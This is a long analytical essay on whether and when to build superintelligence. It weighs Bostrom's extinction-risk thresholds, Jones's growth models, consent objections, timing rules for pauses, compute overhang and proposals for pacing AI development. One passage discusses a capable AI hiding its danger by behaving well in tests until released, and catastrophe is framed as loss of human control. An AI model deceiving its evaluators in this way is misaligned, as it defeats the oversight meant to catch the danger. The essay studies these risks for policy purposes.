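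The impersonal view does not imply that superintelligence should never be built. If humanity needs superintelligence to reach the stars, giving it up for ever would also waste nearly all of the future's potential value, which Bostrom would call an existential catastrophe. Suppose the future without superintelligence would be only a thousandth as valuable as the future with it. If the only choice were between building now and never building, the acceptable risk on the impersonal view would then be 99.9 per cent, higher than on the person-affecting view. If people could settle the galaxies without superintelligence, the acceptable risk would be close to zero. So the two views disagree mainly about how much would be lost by waiting. The impersonal view supports building later and more safely, or finding another way to the same future.

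Bostrom's position has changed less than the contrast suggests, since the 2026 paper puts numbers on an argument he had already made in 2003. He wrote then that someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone. He thought this should lead such a person to emphasise speed, provided that people now alive had some chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits.

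### Higher living standards against extinction

Bostrom's calculation depends almost entirely on longer life. Much of the public case for AI is about prosperity instead, and the economist Charles Jones, whose model of slowing growth appeared earlier, has worked out how much risk prosperity could justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. When the society switches the AI off, growth stops and people keep the standard of living they have reached. The final version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), appeared in American Economic Review: Insights.

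Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1 per cent chance of death therefore costs about 6 per cent of a year's consumption. The AI adds 10 per cent, so running it for the first year is worthwhile. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, richer people care more about staying alive, so the value of a year of life rises faster than consumption. People should switch the AI off when

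*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption *c*, *g* is the growth the AI provides and *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction. With 10 per cent growth and 1 per cent risk, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number, *γ* (gamma). If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, and it reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich as now. Getting there means running the AI for 40 years, with a 33 per cent total risk of extinction. If *γ* is 2, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when people are 57 per cent richer.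 They should switch the AI off after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If *γ* is 3, they should stop after about two and a half years, with a total risk of 2 per cent.

The results are just as sensitive to the level of risk. At a risk of 2 per cent a year, the danger in the first year of use is equivalent to losing 12 per cent of consumption, while growth adds only 10 per cent, so the society should never switch the AI on for any of the three values of *γ*. Jones admits that the two risk figures are "completely made up", and 10 per cent growth is five times the historical American rate.

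Jones's model also overstates the benefit of AI, because the economy grows only while the AI is running. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends his paper by letting ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year continue after the AI is turned off. With *γ* close to 1, the optimal time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31 to 14 per cent.

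### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model is closer to a choice between building AI now and never building it. A society adopts AI permanently and takes the whole extinction risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite immediately. In some versions AI also halves the death rate, so people live for 200 years on average. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking in each case.

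| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Even infinite consumption justifies only a 7 per cent risk when *γ* is 2, because well-being has a ceiling. Well-being in a given year is 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and cannot rise above 7. If the alternative were a world that never got richer, moving from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent. But ordinary growth would gradually bring people closer to 7 anyway, which halves the justifiable risk to about 7 per cent.

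Longer lives don't run into this limit. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year after allowing for births, and deaths add another 1 per cent. Halving the death rate lowers the total from 2 to 1.5 per cent a year, which makes the future a third more valuable even if nobody gets richer. That alone justifies a 25 per cent risk. With Bostrom's much lower death rate, the justified risk would be about 46 per cent. Most of the gap between that and his 97 per cent comes from discounting.

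The effect of giving more weight to the future depends on whether AI lengthens lives. If it doesn't, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If it does, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 per cent, because people in every later generation would live longer too. Caring about future people is therefore not always a reason for caution. This result assumes that a world without AI would never find another way to lengthen lives.

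Nobody knows the right value of *γ*. Jones finds values of 1 or less unappealing, since they imply that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. If *γ* is 2 or more, wealth justifies very little risk, and the case for building depends on health. The median expert forecast is a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid, although this includes disasters far short of extinction. That is more than the 4.9 per cent risk people should accept if they expect AI only to make them richer, but less than the 29 per cent they should accept if they also expect it to double their lifespans.

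A risk below the threshold is still worth reducing. Jones points out in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. On that basis, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones counts only people who already exist, so the person-affecting view can support very heavy spending on safety, even though Bostrom uses it to argue that a large risk may be worth taking.

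### Future people and what existing people want

The mathematician Olle Häggström was shocked that Bostrom, whose earlier work drew so much attention to existential risk, would argue this way. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and counts their well-being rather than what they want. He doubts that an ordinary person would say 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept in return for living to 1,000. He thinks the question would baffle her. He offers no survey, but he is surely right that many people want humanity to continue after they die.

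He also accuses Bostrom of protecting himself with a "deniability clause". Bostrom writes that he is taking the person-affecting view for now and leaving the impersonal one for later work. The accusation is that this always lets him disown a reckless conclusion as merely the result of an assumption. The complaint is partly fair, because Bostrom opens his abstract by stating the surgery comparison as fact and mentions the person-affecting view only in the next sentence. But Bostrom also says clearly that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

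Bostrom has told critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can usefully study the parts separately, as he did with the impersonal view in 2003. He adds that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. They do, but a government can put its current citizens first and still care a great deal about whether the country exists in a hundred years.

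Adding a value for humanity's survival to Bostrom's formula changes his result greatly only if that value is large. Suppose a woman values humanity's survival as much as another 40 years of her own life, and humanity would survive without superintelligence. Not building is then worth 80 years to her and success is worth 1,440, so her threshold falls only from 97 to 94 per cent. The fall is small because Bostrom assumes that success would give existing people very long lives. If she values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of her own life, the threshold falls to 49 per cent.

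### Children, the old and the poor

Bostrom's average includes children, but it hides how the risk they should accept differs from the risk older people should accept. The difference is small if success gives everyone 1,400 years: a child with 75 years left should accept a risk of up to 95 per cent, and an old man with ten years left up to 99 per cent. If success adds only 20 years to each life, the limits fall to 21 per cent for the child and 67 per cent for the old man. A launch with a 40 per cent risk would then be good for the old man and bad for the child.

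Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. He thinks that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He argues that the case for speed is stronger if a government gives extra weight to people who are worse off. Jones finds a similar pattern for income. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth, while someone who consumes twice as much as the average should accept less than 0.8 per cent.

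Parents might still want to protect their children from a gamble they would take for themselves. Bostrom expects such wishes to roughly cancel out, because a grandmother may prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they may prefer to hurry for hers. This is plausible for affection between people who are already alive. But if a couple only hope to have grandchildren one day, there are no grandchildren yet who could prefer to hurry for the couple's sake.

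The poor might also bear the risk without getting the reward. Bostrom's formula assumes that everyone receives the treatments. Suppose only a tenth of people got 1,400 years and the rest still had 40. The average would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77 per cent, but nine people in ten would have risked their lives without gaining any extra years. Bostrom mentions that some countries and individuals may gain more than others, but his paper does not analyse the problem.

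Because the formula uses an average, it would favour a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, slightly more than without the launch, but almost everyone would call such a launch mass murder. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected share of people who die, so the formula can be read this way. Jones acknowledges that his models also treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people think the two are different, which could lead them to accept less risk.

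### Longer lives without superintelligence

People could have more than 40 years left even if no one builds superintelligence. Biologists might learn to slow ageing on their own, or with AI systems that fall well short of superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify waiting much longer, and he models what would happen if death rates fell before a launch.

A modest improvement in medicine would make little difference to the choice between building now and never building. If it doubled the average person's remaining life to 80 years, the threshold would still be 94 per cent, and at 200 years it would be 86 per cent. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, however, a remaining life of 200 years would bring the threshold down to about 12 per cent, because someone who discounts the future at that rate would already have most of what she wanted from superintelligence.

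The breakthrough also doesn't have to be certain. Suppose ordinary medicine has a one in four chance of giving people now alive the full 1,400 years, and that otherwise they get 40. Their life expectancy without superintelligence is then 380 years, and the threshold is 73 per cent.

Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. This is a serious gap, because his argument depends heavily on how long people would otherwise live. He has replied to critics that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far. That is a fair reason to think a breakthrough is unlikely, but ordinary medicine could weaken his case even if it achieved less than superintelligence would, and AI is already speeding up some medical research.

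### Gambling with people who have not agreed

A heart patient can refuse surgery, and other patients can still choose it. Nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. The surgery comparison therefore leaves out the patient's consent, which is what makes risky surgery acceptable.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver whose way is blocked by a rising bridge. The driver asks his passengers, a family of three, whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse.

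The example is consistent with Bostrom's arithmetic, which also supports refusing. For a passenger with 40 years left, a 1 per cent chance of death means losing 146 days of life on average, far more than five minutes. If the passengers were dying and the only hospital that could save them was across the bridge, they might tell the driver to jump. But he would still wrong them if he jumped without asking, however good the odds were.

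Häggström complains that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent". Bostrom does discuss groups whose interests conflict, but he adds up their weighted interests and does not ask whether anyone has a right to refuse. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on earth to agree would amount to a ban. He asks instead for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom's side could answer that refusing to build also imposes a choice on people. A dying woman who would take the risk loses her only chance if other people vote against building AI. This harm is real, and the people who suffer it have little time to change anyone's mind. But failing to save her is different from killing someone else in the attempt. Doctors are not allowed to give one patient an experimental treatment that endangers everyone else in the hospital, even if she will certainly die without it.

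A majority vote would not fully solve the problem either. Young children could not vote, although they have the most years of ordinary life to lose, and a majority made up of old or desperate people could vote to risk everyone else's lives. Voters would also need to understand the risk to give informed consent, and researchers' own estimates of it range from 0 to 100 per cent.

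## How long to wait before building

Building superintelligence later is a middle course between building it now and never building it. If research on controlling AI makes progress, waiting reduces step risk (the risk from the launch itself), but state risk builds up in the meantime. The best time to launch is when another month of waiting would add as much state risk as it removes in step risk.

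### The simplest timing rule

Bostrom cites a minimal model of this trade-off that Binder published in 2021. The only aim in the model is to reach a successful launch. Every year before the launch brings a background hazard *δ* of dying from something else. The launch itself kills everyone with probability *p*, and safety research makes *p* fall at a rate *λ*. The chance of surviving *t* years and then launching successfully is

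*e*^(−*δt*) × (1 − *p*)

Waiting a little longer shrinks the first factor at a rate of *δ* a year. It raises the second factor at a rate of *λp* / (1 − *p*), because the launch risk falls by *λp* a year and the chance of success is 1 − *p*. The loss and the gain are equal when

*p* = *δ* / (*δ* + *λ*)

So the rule is to wait while the launch risk is above this value and to launch once it has fallen that far.

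Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 per cent. An average person with 40 years left faces a hazard of about 2.5 per cent a year. The hazard for humanity as a whole is much lower. The table uses 0.1 per cent, the starting figure in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation.

| *λ* | Best wait if *δ* = 2.5% | Launch risk by then | Chance of success | Best wait if *δ* = 0.1% | Launch risk by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
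| 1 | 3 years | 2.4% | 90% | 6 years | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 7.5 years | 11% | 74% | 23 years | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 8 years | 33% | 54% | 65 years | 2% |
| 0.01 | None | 50% | 50% | 170 years | 9% |

If the hazard is 2.5 per cent a year, launching early is best when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. When *λ* is 1, the risk falls by 63 per cent a year, so hardly any is left after three years. When *λ* is 0.01, a year of waiting lowers the launch risk by only half a percentage point, which is not worth a 2.5 per cent chance of dying first. The best wait is longest, about nine years, when *λ* is roughly 0.08.

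A long wait can achieve little. At *λ* = 0.05, waiting eight years raises the chance of success only from 50 to 54 per cent, while at *λ* = 1, waiting three years raises it to 90 per cent.

The last two columns show that the best waiting time depends heavily on whose survival counts. In one case, someone who cares only whether humanity survives should wait 65 years, while someone who cares only about her own survival should wait eight. A government that expects to be conquered if it delays would also use a high hazard, and would accept a launch risk far above what is best for everyone else.

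*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk* gives a simpler test: delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks. This test leaves out the speed of safety research. In the bottom row of the table, a launch is twenty times as dangerous as a year of waiting, but a person with a hazard of 2.5 per cent should still launch at once.

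Binder's model simplifies the choice by giving no value to the years people live before the launch and treating all successful launches as equally good. It assumes that one decision-maker could launch today and that nobody learns anything while waiting that would change the plan. It also assumes that both rates stay constant and that a failed launch kills everyone, which rules out a lasting tyranny.

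### Bostrom's waiting times

Bostrom makes up for some of these omissions in a series of larger models. They build on the comparison in the previous section, in which a successful launch gives people 1,400 years instead of 40. In the first of them, a person's expected remaining years are

(1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*) / *m*₁

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are again her yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch. The first term is the time she expects to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until then, times the chance of success, times 1,400 years. The total is highest when

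*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *λ*)

This is almost the same as Binder's rule, because *m*₁ is tiny. A few extra years before the launch matter little compared with 1,400 years after it.

The table gives the waiting times Bostrom finds best for different starting risks. He measures safety progress as the percentage by which the launch risk falls each year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
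|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

(For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the paper prints 14.3 years, the same as for 80 per cent. This looks like a slip, since the formula gives 31.4.)

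Most of the waits are under ten years, and at a starting risk of 5 per cent the wait is always less than one year. The percentages in the left-hand column are illustrative, chosen to range from almost no progress to extremely fast progress. The paper does not identify which row describes the real world.

Discounting the future lengthens the waits, because it reduces the value of a very long life. With a discount rate *r*, the risk at which to launch becomes (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r* + *λ*). At a discount rate of 3 per cent, someone facing a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year should wait 29 years instead of launching at once. If the risk falls by only 0.1 per cent a year, the wait is 142 years, by which time fewer than 3 per cent of the people alive today would still be alive at the model's death rate. If the risk halves every year, the best wait is 3.9 years with or without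 discounting.

A better life after the launch, by contrast, shortens the wait. If life became twice as good, the 29-year wait would disappear. But if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year and the discount rate is 3 per cent, a person should still wait while the risk is above about 34 per cent, however good life after the launch would be, because waiting improves her chance of living to see it. If the improvement in quality of life is large enough, a higher discount rate brings the launch forward instead of delaying it, because an impatient person wants the improvement sooner.

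Bostrom then combines a 3 per cent discount rate and a doubled quality of life with the assumption that each extra year adds less value than the one before. If the risk starts at 50 per cent or more and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 8 to 14 years. The launch would still have about a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the risk falls by 50 per cent a year, the best wait is about four years and the remaining risk is about 4 per cent.

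Calling a 21 per cent risk of extinction optimal is startling, but it follows from counting only people who already exist, who have a limited number of years to wait. With the same rate of safety progress and a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, Binder's rule means waiting until the risk is below 1 per cent.

### Fast development, then a pause

In the models so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks progress will be uneven. He expects a burst once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, then a slowdown as researchers solve the easier problems. He deliberately does not define AGI exactly, but it broadly means AI that can do most of what people can do. Before it exists, researchers must study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can examine AGI itself, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research.

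In one of his scenarios AGI is available now. The last column follows a launch risk that starts at 50 per cent.

| Stage after AGI arrives | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Fourth | No end | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

Under Bostrom's assumed schedule of progress, the first 16 months of waiting remove almost half of the danger, and the next five years remove less than a quarter of the rest. The best pause before launching is therefore 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent or more. The same lengths recur because they are the points at which progress slows down in this schedule. A different schedule would give different pauses.

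If a month of research is most useful just after AGI arrives, it can make sense to reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is ten years away, the risk starts at 50 per cent, and research lowers it by 5 per cent a year until then. A planner who could speed up development would build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. If the risk started at 95 per cent, she would no longer want to launch early.

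This model assumes that AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so a finished system is safe until then. That is hard to believe after the Hugging Face incident, in which most of the agents ran on an unreleased AI model. A company that pauses after finishing an AGI already has a dangerous system running, and its researchers can learn something useful from testing it only if they give it enough freedom. The model also assumes that racing to AGI adds no danger, but a hurried company might skip precautions it would otherwise have taken.

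The plan would also be difficult in practice, because it requires a company to hurry for years and then stop when its product is most valuable and its rivals are close behind. Bostrom acknowledges that a leading developer's advantage is probably only a few months, which might not cover even the first two stages.

The best length for a pause also depends on death rates during it. If death rates fell to those of a healthy 20-year-old when AGI arrived, the 1.3-year pause for a 50 per cent risk would grow to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent. If death rates doubled, the pause for an 80 per cent risk would shrink from 6.3 years to 2.6. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in death rates is more likely than a sudden fall, because new weapons can spread faster than new treatments, which need long clinical trials.

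One critic suggested cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them later, as a way to wait without losing the people who die. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would justify a longer wait, though he noted that hardly anyone signs up for it. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which he took as another reason to hold off any pause as long as possible.

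### Waiting for test results

A planner should also adjust the launch date as she learns more, rather than fix it years ahead. Bostrom models this by assuming that the initial risk from the first AGI is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the current risk. The planner revises her estimate of the risk after each test and launches when it is low enough.

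Testing always helps in the model, but it doesn't always make the launch safer. In one scenario it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another it shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent, because the planner launches sooner after good results.

The tests are crude. A system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five, and one with a 10 per cent chance passes nine times out of ten, so a few passes do little to tell them apart. The tests also assume that a dangerous system cannot hide the danger by behaving well until it is released. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable system to do exactly that. If they are right, a long run of passes would bring the launch forward but give little evidence about the danger. Bostrom makes the separate point that tests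 are worthless unless the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

### How a pause can backfire

A delay that looks good in a model can go wrong in practice. The best-known reason is a compute overhang, a buildup of unused computing power. Suppose governments ban companies from training more capable AI for two years but let chip factories keep working and researchers keep improving their methods. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If that trend continued, developers would have sixteen times as much computing power for training when the pause ended.

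A company could then make in one step a jump that would otherwise have taken several generations of models. Nobody would have tested the systems in between or seen them fail in small ways. This matters because the most hopeful reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that developers will learn from weaker systems as they go. In a more extreme version, which Bostrom also describes, the pause lasts until consumer computers can run a dangerous model. By then governments could no longer enforce the pause.

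The overhang is most worrying if a pause ends suddenly, perhaps because a new government repeals it, with no rules for what comes next. A government could instead limit how fast training may expand after the pause, which would force companies to build the intermediate systems anyway. Companies would also probably order fewer chips during a pause if they could not use them for new models, so the stock would grow more slowly than if the trend continued.

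Bostrom lists many other ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause could come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. It could produce rules that keep companies busy with paperwork without lowering the risk. Work could move to secret programmes or less careful countries, and an exemption for national security could push it into the armed forces. If campaigners warn of disaster and none comes, people may ignore the next warning.

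Some of these harms belong to the dystopian side of the dilemma. Enforcing a long pause could require a powerful system of control, and a temporary halt could become permanent. Bostrom compares the second danger to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but keeps deciding to do it a little later. Even if nobody is weak-willed, the people in power may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, after which their successors will be in the same position.

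Bostrom gives no probabilities for the ways a pause might go wrong, and it is easy to write a similar list for any policy, including racing ahead. Some of the items are also in tension, because a pause that drives research underground is weak, while one that turns into a permanent ban is very strong. The list is more useful for choosing between kinds of pause. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company using up its own lead to take extra precautions, because that pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, though this also means it can't last long.

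### Slowing down until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, wants a much longer delay. In July 2026 it proposed putting off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. The group became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a story about how a race between AI companies could end in disaster. The new proposal has six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. They don't think people can prevent superintelligence for ever, but they think its arrival could be spread over a decade or so instead of a single year.

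The plan depends on an international deal under which the United States and China would slow down in ways each side could verify. Several companies in several countries would move slowly towards superintelligence at the same time, so that none of them could use it to dominate the rest. They would publish everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check their work. Kokotajlo admits that governments will probably not listen, but he told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would be best.

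Fourteen years is a long wait compared with most in Bostrom's first table, but the table includes a similar one. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's worked example puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent if development goes ahead at full speed. If that were the risk of launching today, and it fell by 10 per cent a year, the formula behind the table would give a wait of 13 years. If the starting risk were 20 per cent, the wait would be eight months. Much of the apparent dispute between supporters of a delay to 2040 and supporters of a short pause is therefore about how dangerous AI is and how fast that can change. People who give weight to future generations can support the longer delay even if the risk is much lower.

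A date does not tell a company what to do next month. Gan describes four options that the AI Futures Project has set out for pacing a leading company, meaning slowing it down deliberately without necessarily stopping it:

- The company temporarily stops improving its most capable models and uses all its computing power to serve customers.
- It must devote minimum shares of its computing power to customers and to safety research that it publishes. With the suggested minimums of 70 and 25 per cent, at most 5 per cent is left for making models more capable.
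- It may use only older models in its own AI research, for example those from nine months earlier. This slows the feedback in which each model helps to build the next.
- Outside assessors estimate the risk it creates and hold it below a limit, such as a 1 per cent existential risk per month.

If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every month for a year, the total chance of a catastrophe would be about 30 per cent. A limit of 1 per cent a month is therefore tolerable only if the companies stay well below it most of the time. It also requires assessors who can tell a monthly risk of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

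### A risk ceiling and a deadline

A government that controls how fast its companies develop AI wants to keep the danger low without letting a rival country overtake it. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether such a government can promise both to cap the monthly hazard of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control, and to delay no advance by more than a fixed number of months.

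Gan's model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that dominates the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. In the model, a company moving at full speed gives 45 per cent of its computing power to customers, 50 per cent to research that makes models more capable, and 5 per cent to safety research. At that pace, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when capability is rising fastest.

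The hazard at any moment is

(*h* + *k* × speed) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state risk of having a model that capable in use, and *k* × speed is the step risk of moving on to a stronger one. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard of the present model and of every later one. If the company learns nothing more about safety in the extra time, slowing down only adds to the state risk.

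The deadline in the example is 12 months, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The whole journey may therefore take 30 months. The maximum hazard is 4.9 per cent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk alone would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. At the productivity that Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company uses all its computing power for safety. The total is at least 17.2 months, which fits within 30 months. If safety research were only half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. The company can keep both only if productivity is at least 57 per cent (17.2/30) of what Gan assumes.

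That calculation leaves no computing power for building the final model, so Gan also constructs a workable policy. The company does only safety research for the first 12 months, then follows the full-speed course of development a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after a year the company has four times as much and needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to advance at the original pace. The rest goes to safety. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed level.

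At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. The comparison slightly understates the policy's benefit, because the 75 per cent figure assumes the higher productivity. The computing power that accumulates during the pause, which looked like a danger earlier, makes the policy work, but only if the company uses it for safety research and keeps development at its original pace. Somebody must therefore enforce the rule after the pause as well as during it.

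Customers would get no AI services for 30 months and would lose about 13 per cent of their value over five years. The five-year loss is fairly small because the company has far more computing power in the later years. A government with good enough evidence to know that productivity was as high as Gan assumes could settle for 7.5 months of pure safety research, which would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1 per cent.

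The 8 per cent figure depends on assumptions that are easy to doubt:

- The danger ends when the final model arrives. The model counts no catastrophe after that.
- What researchers learn from early models protects people equally well from much stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this.
- The company obeys the rule, and the rival appears only as a 12-month limit.
- Computing power keeps growing whatever the rule. A company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for it.

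Gan acknowledges most of this and calls the numbers a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. He also repeats the calculation with a full-speed risk of 25, 10 and 5 per cent. The required productivity stays the same, but only because he lowers the ceiling in step with the risk. With the original ceiling and a full-speed risk of 10 per cent, the final model would be only about four times too dangerous, and roughly six months of safety research at the assumed productivity could be enough.

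Bostrom wants the pause to come late, when researchers can study the finished system. Gan's policy puts it at the start, when models are still fairly safe and a year of waiting adds less than 2 per cent to the total risk. Gan accepts that later research may be more productive. But if development continues at full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling after 13 months, and a pause that begins after that cannot undo the danger people have already faced.

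### The missing number

Both promises depend on how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan writes that "nobody has measured" this. He derives his own figure from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict outside assessment would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. He treats this cut as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and works out that research at the usual 5 per cent share of computing power must remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger every month. The figure therefore depends on a guess about the size of the cut and an assumption that a 12-month pause would produce it.

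The rate of 8.3 per cent a month is also optimistic compared with some of Bostrom's. It removes 64 per cent a year, whereas Bostrom calls 10 per cent a year "moderate". If 10 per cent were the true yearly rate at the usual share, a company in Gan's model that spent everything on safety would need at least 14 years to get the final model under the ceiling. A 12-month deadline would then be far too short, and a delay to 2040 would be about right.

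Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, and that pacing AI development could give it another year or two. Gan calls this a reason for optimism but not a number a regulator can rely on. Researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test and whether a new training method halves that rate. They can't yet say whether halving it also halves the chance of a catastrophe, because the method might remove only the misbehaviour that tests detect.

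A government that has to act without knowing the number can choose whether to accept uncertainty about timing or about danger. If it fixes how companies divide their computing power, it knows roughly when each advance will come, but the danger could be much greater than it hoped. If it fixes a ceiling on danger, weak safety research could delay development for years. Gan shows that the government cannot guarantee a ceiling below the final model's unprotected state risk by any deadline unless it can rule out very unproductive safety research.

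## Whether one country, or all of them, could choose not to build

A government that delays superintelligence, or decides never to build it, controls only what happens inside its own borders. The usual objection is that somebody else will build it anyway, so a country that abstains only leaves the technology to its rivals. Even supporters of a ban accept part of this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

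### When one country stops alone

These estimates leave out how much a follower learns from the leader, for example by reading its papers and copying its methods. A leader that stops also stops producing ideas to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes this in a model of two countries. The follower's own research moves it forward at speed *a*, and copying closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap *G* each month. If the leader halts and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after

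ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

Copying slows as the gap closes, so a follower that is six months behind and gets 80 per cent of its progress by copying needs about 12 months to catch up. Nobody has measured the share of progress that comes from copying. Gan again infers it from the AI Futures Project's estimate of 12 months, and gets 81 per cent in his full model.

If both countries race in this model, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the chance falls to 29 per cent. These figures hold only if all danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to shut down the other project. If the follower carries on, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore depends on what the leader does after it wins.

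A leader that stopped for good would eventually fall behind, but it would still slow its rival. At full speed, Gan's leader completes the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months. If it stops for three years, the follower overtakes it but still hasn't completed that stretch after 39 months. Abstaining alone might therefore delay superintelligence by at least 21 months. Whether the delay is worth losing the lead depends on whether a country mainly fears foreign domination or expects any superintelligence to escape control, in which case it matters little who builds it.

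### A two-country example

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each choose whether to build superintelligence or hold back. In the table, the first number in each pair is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
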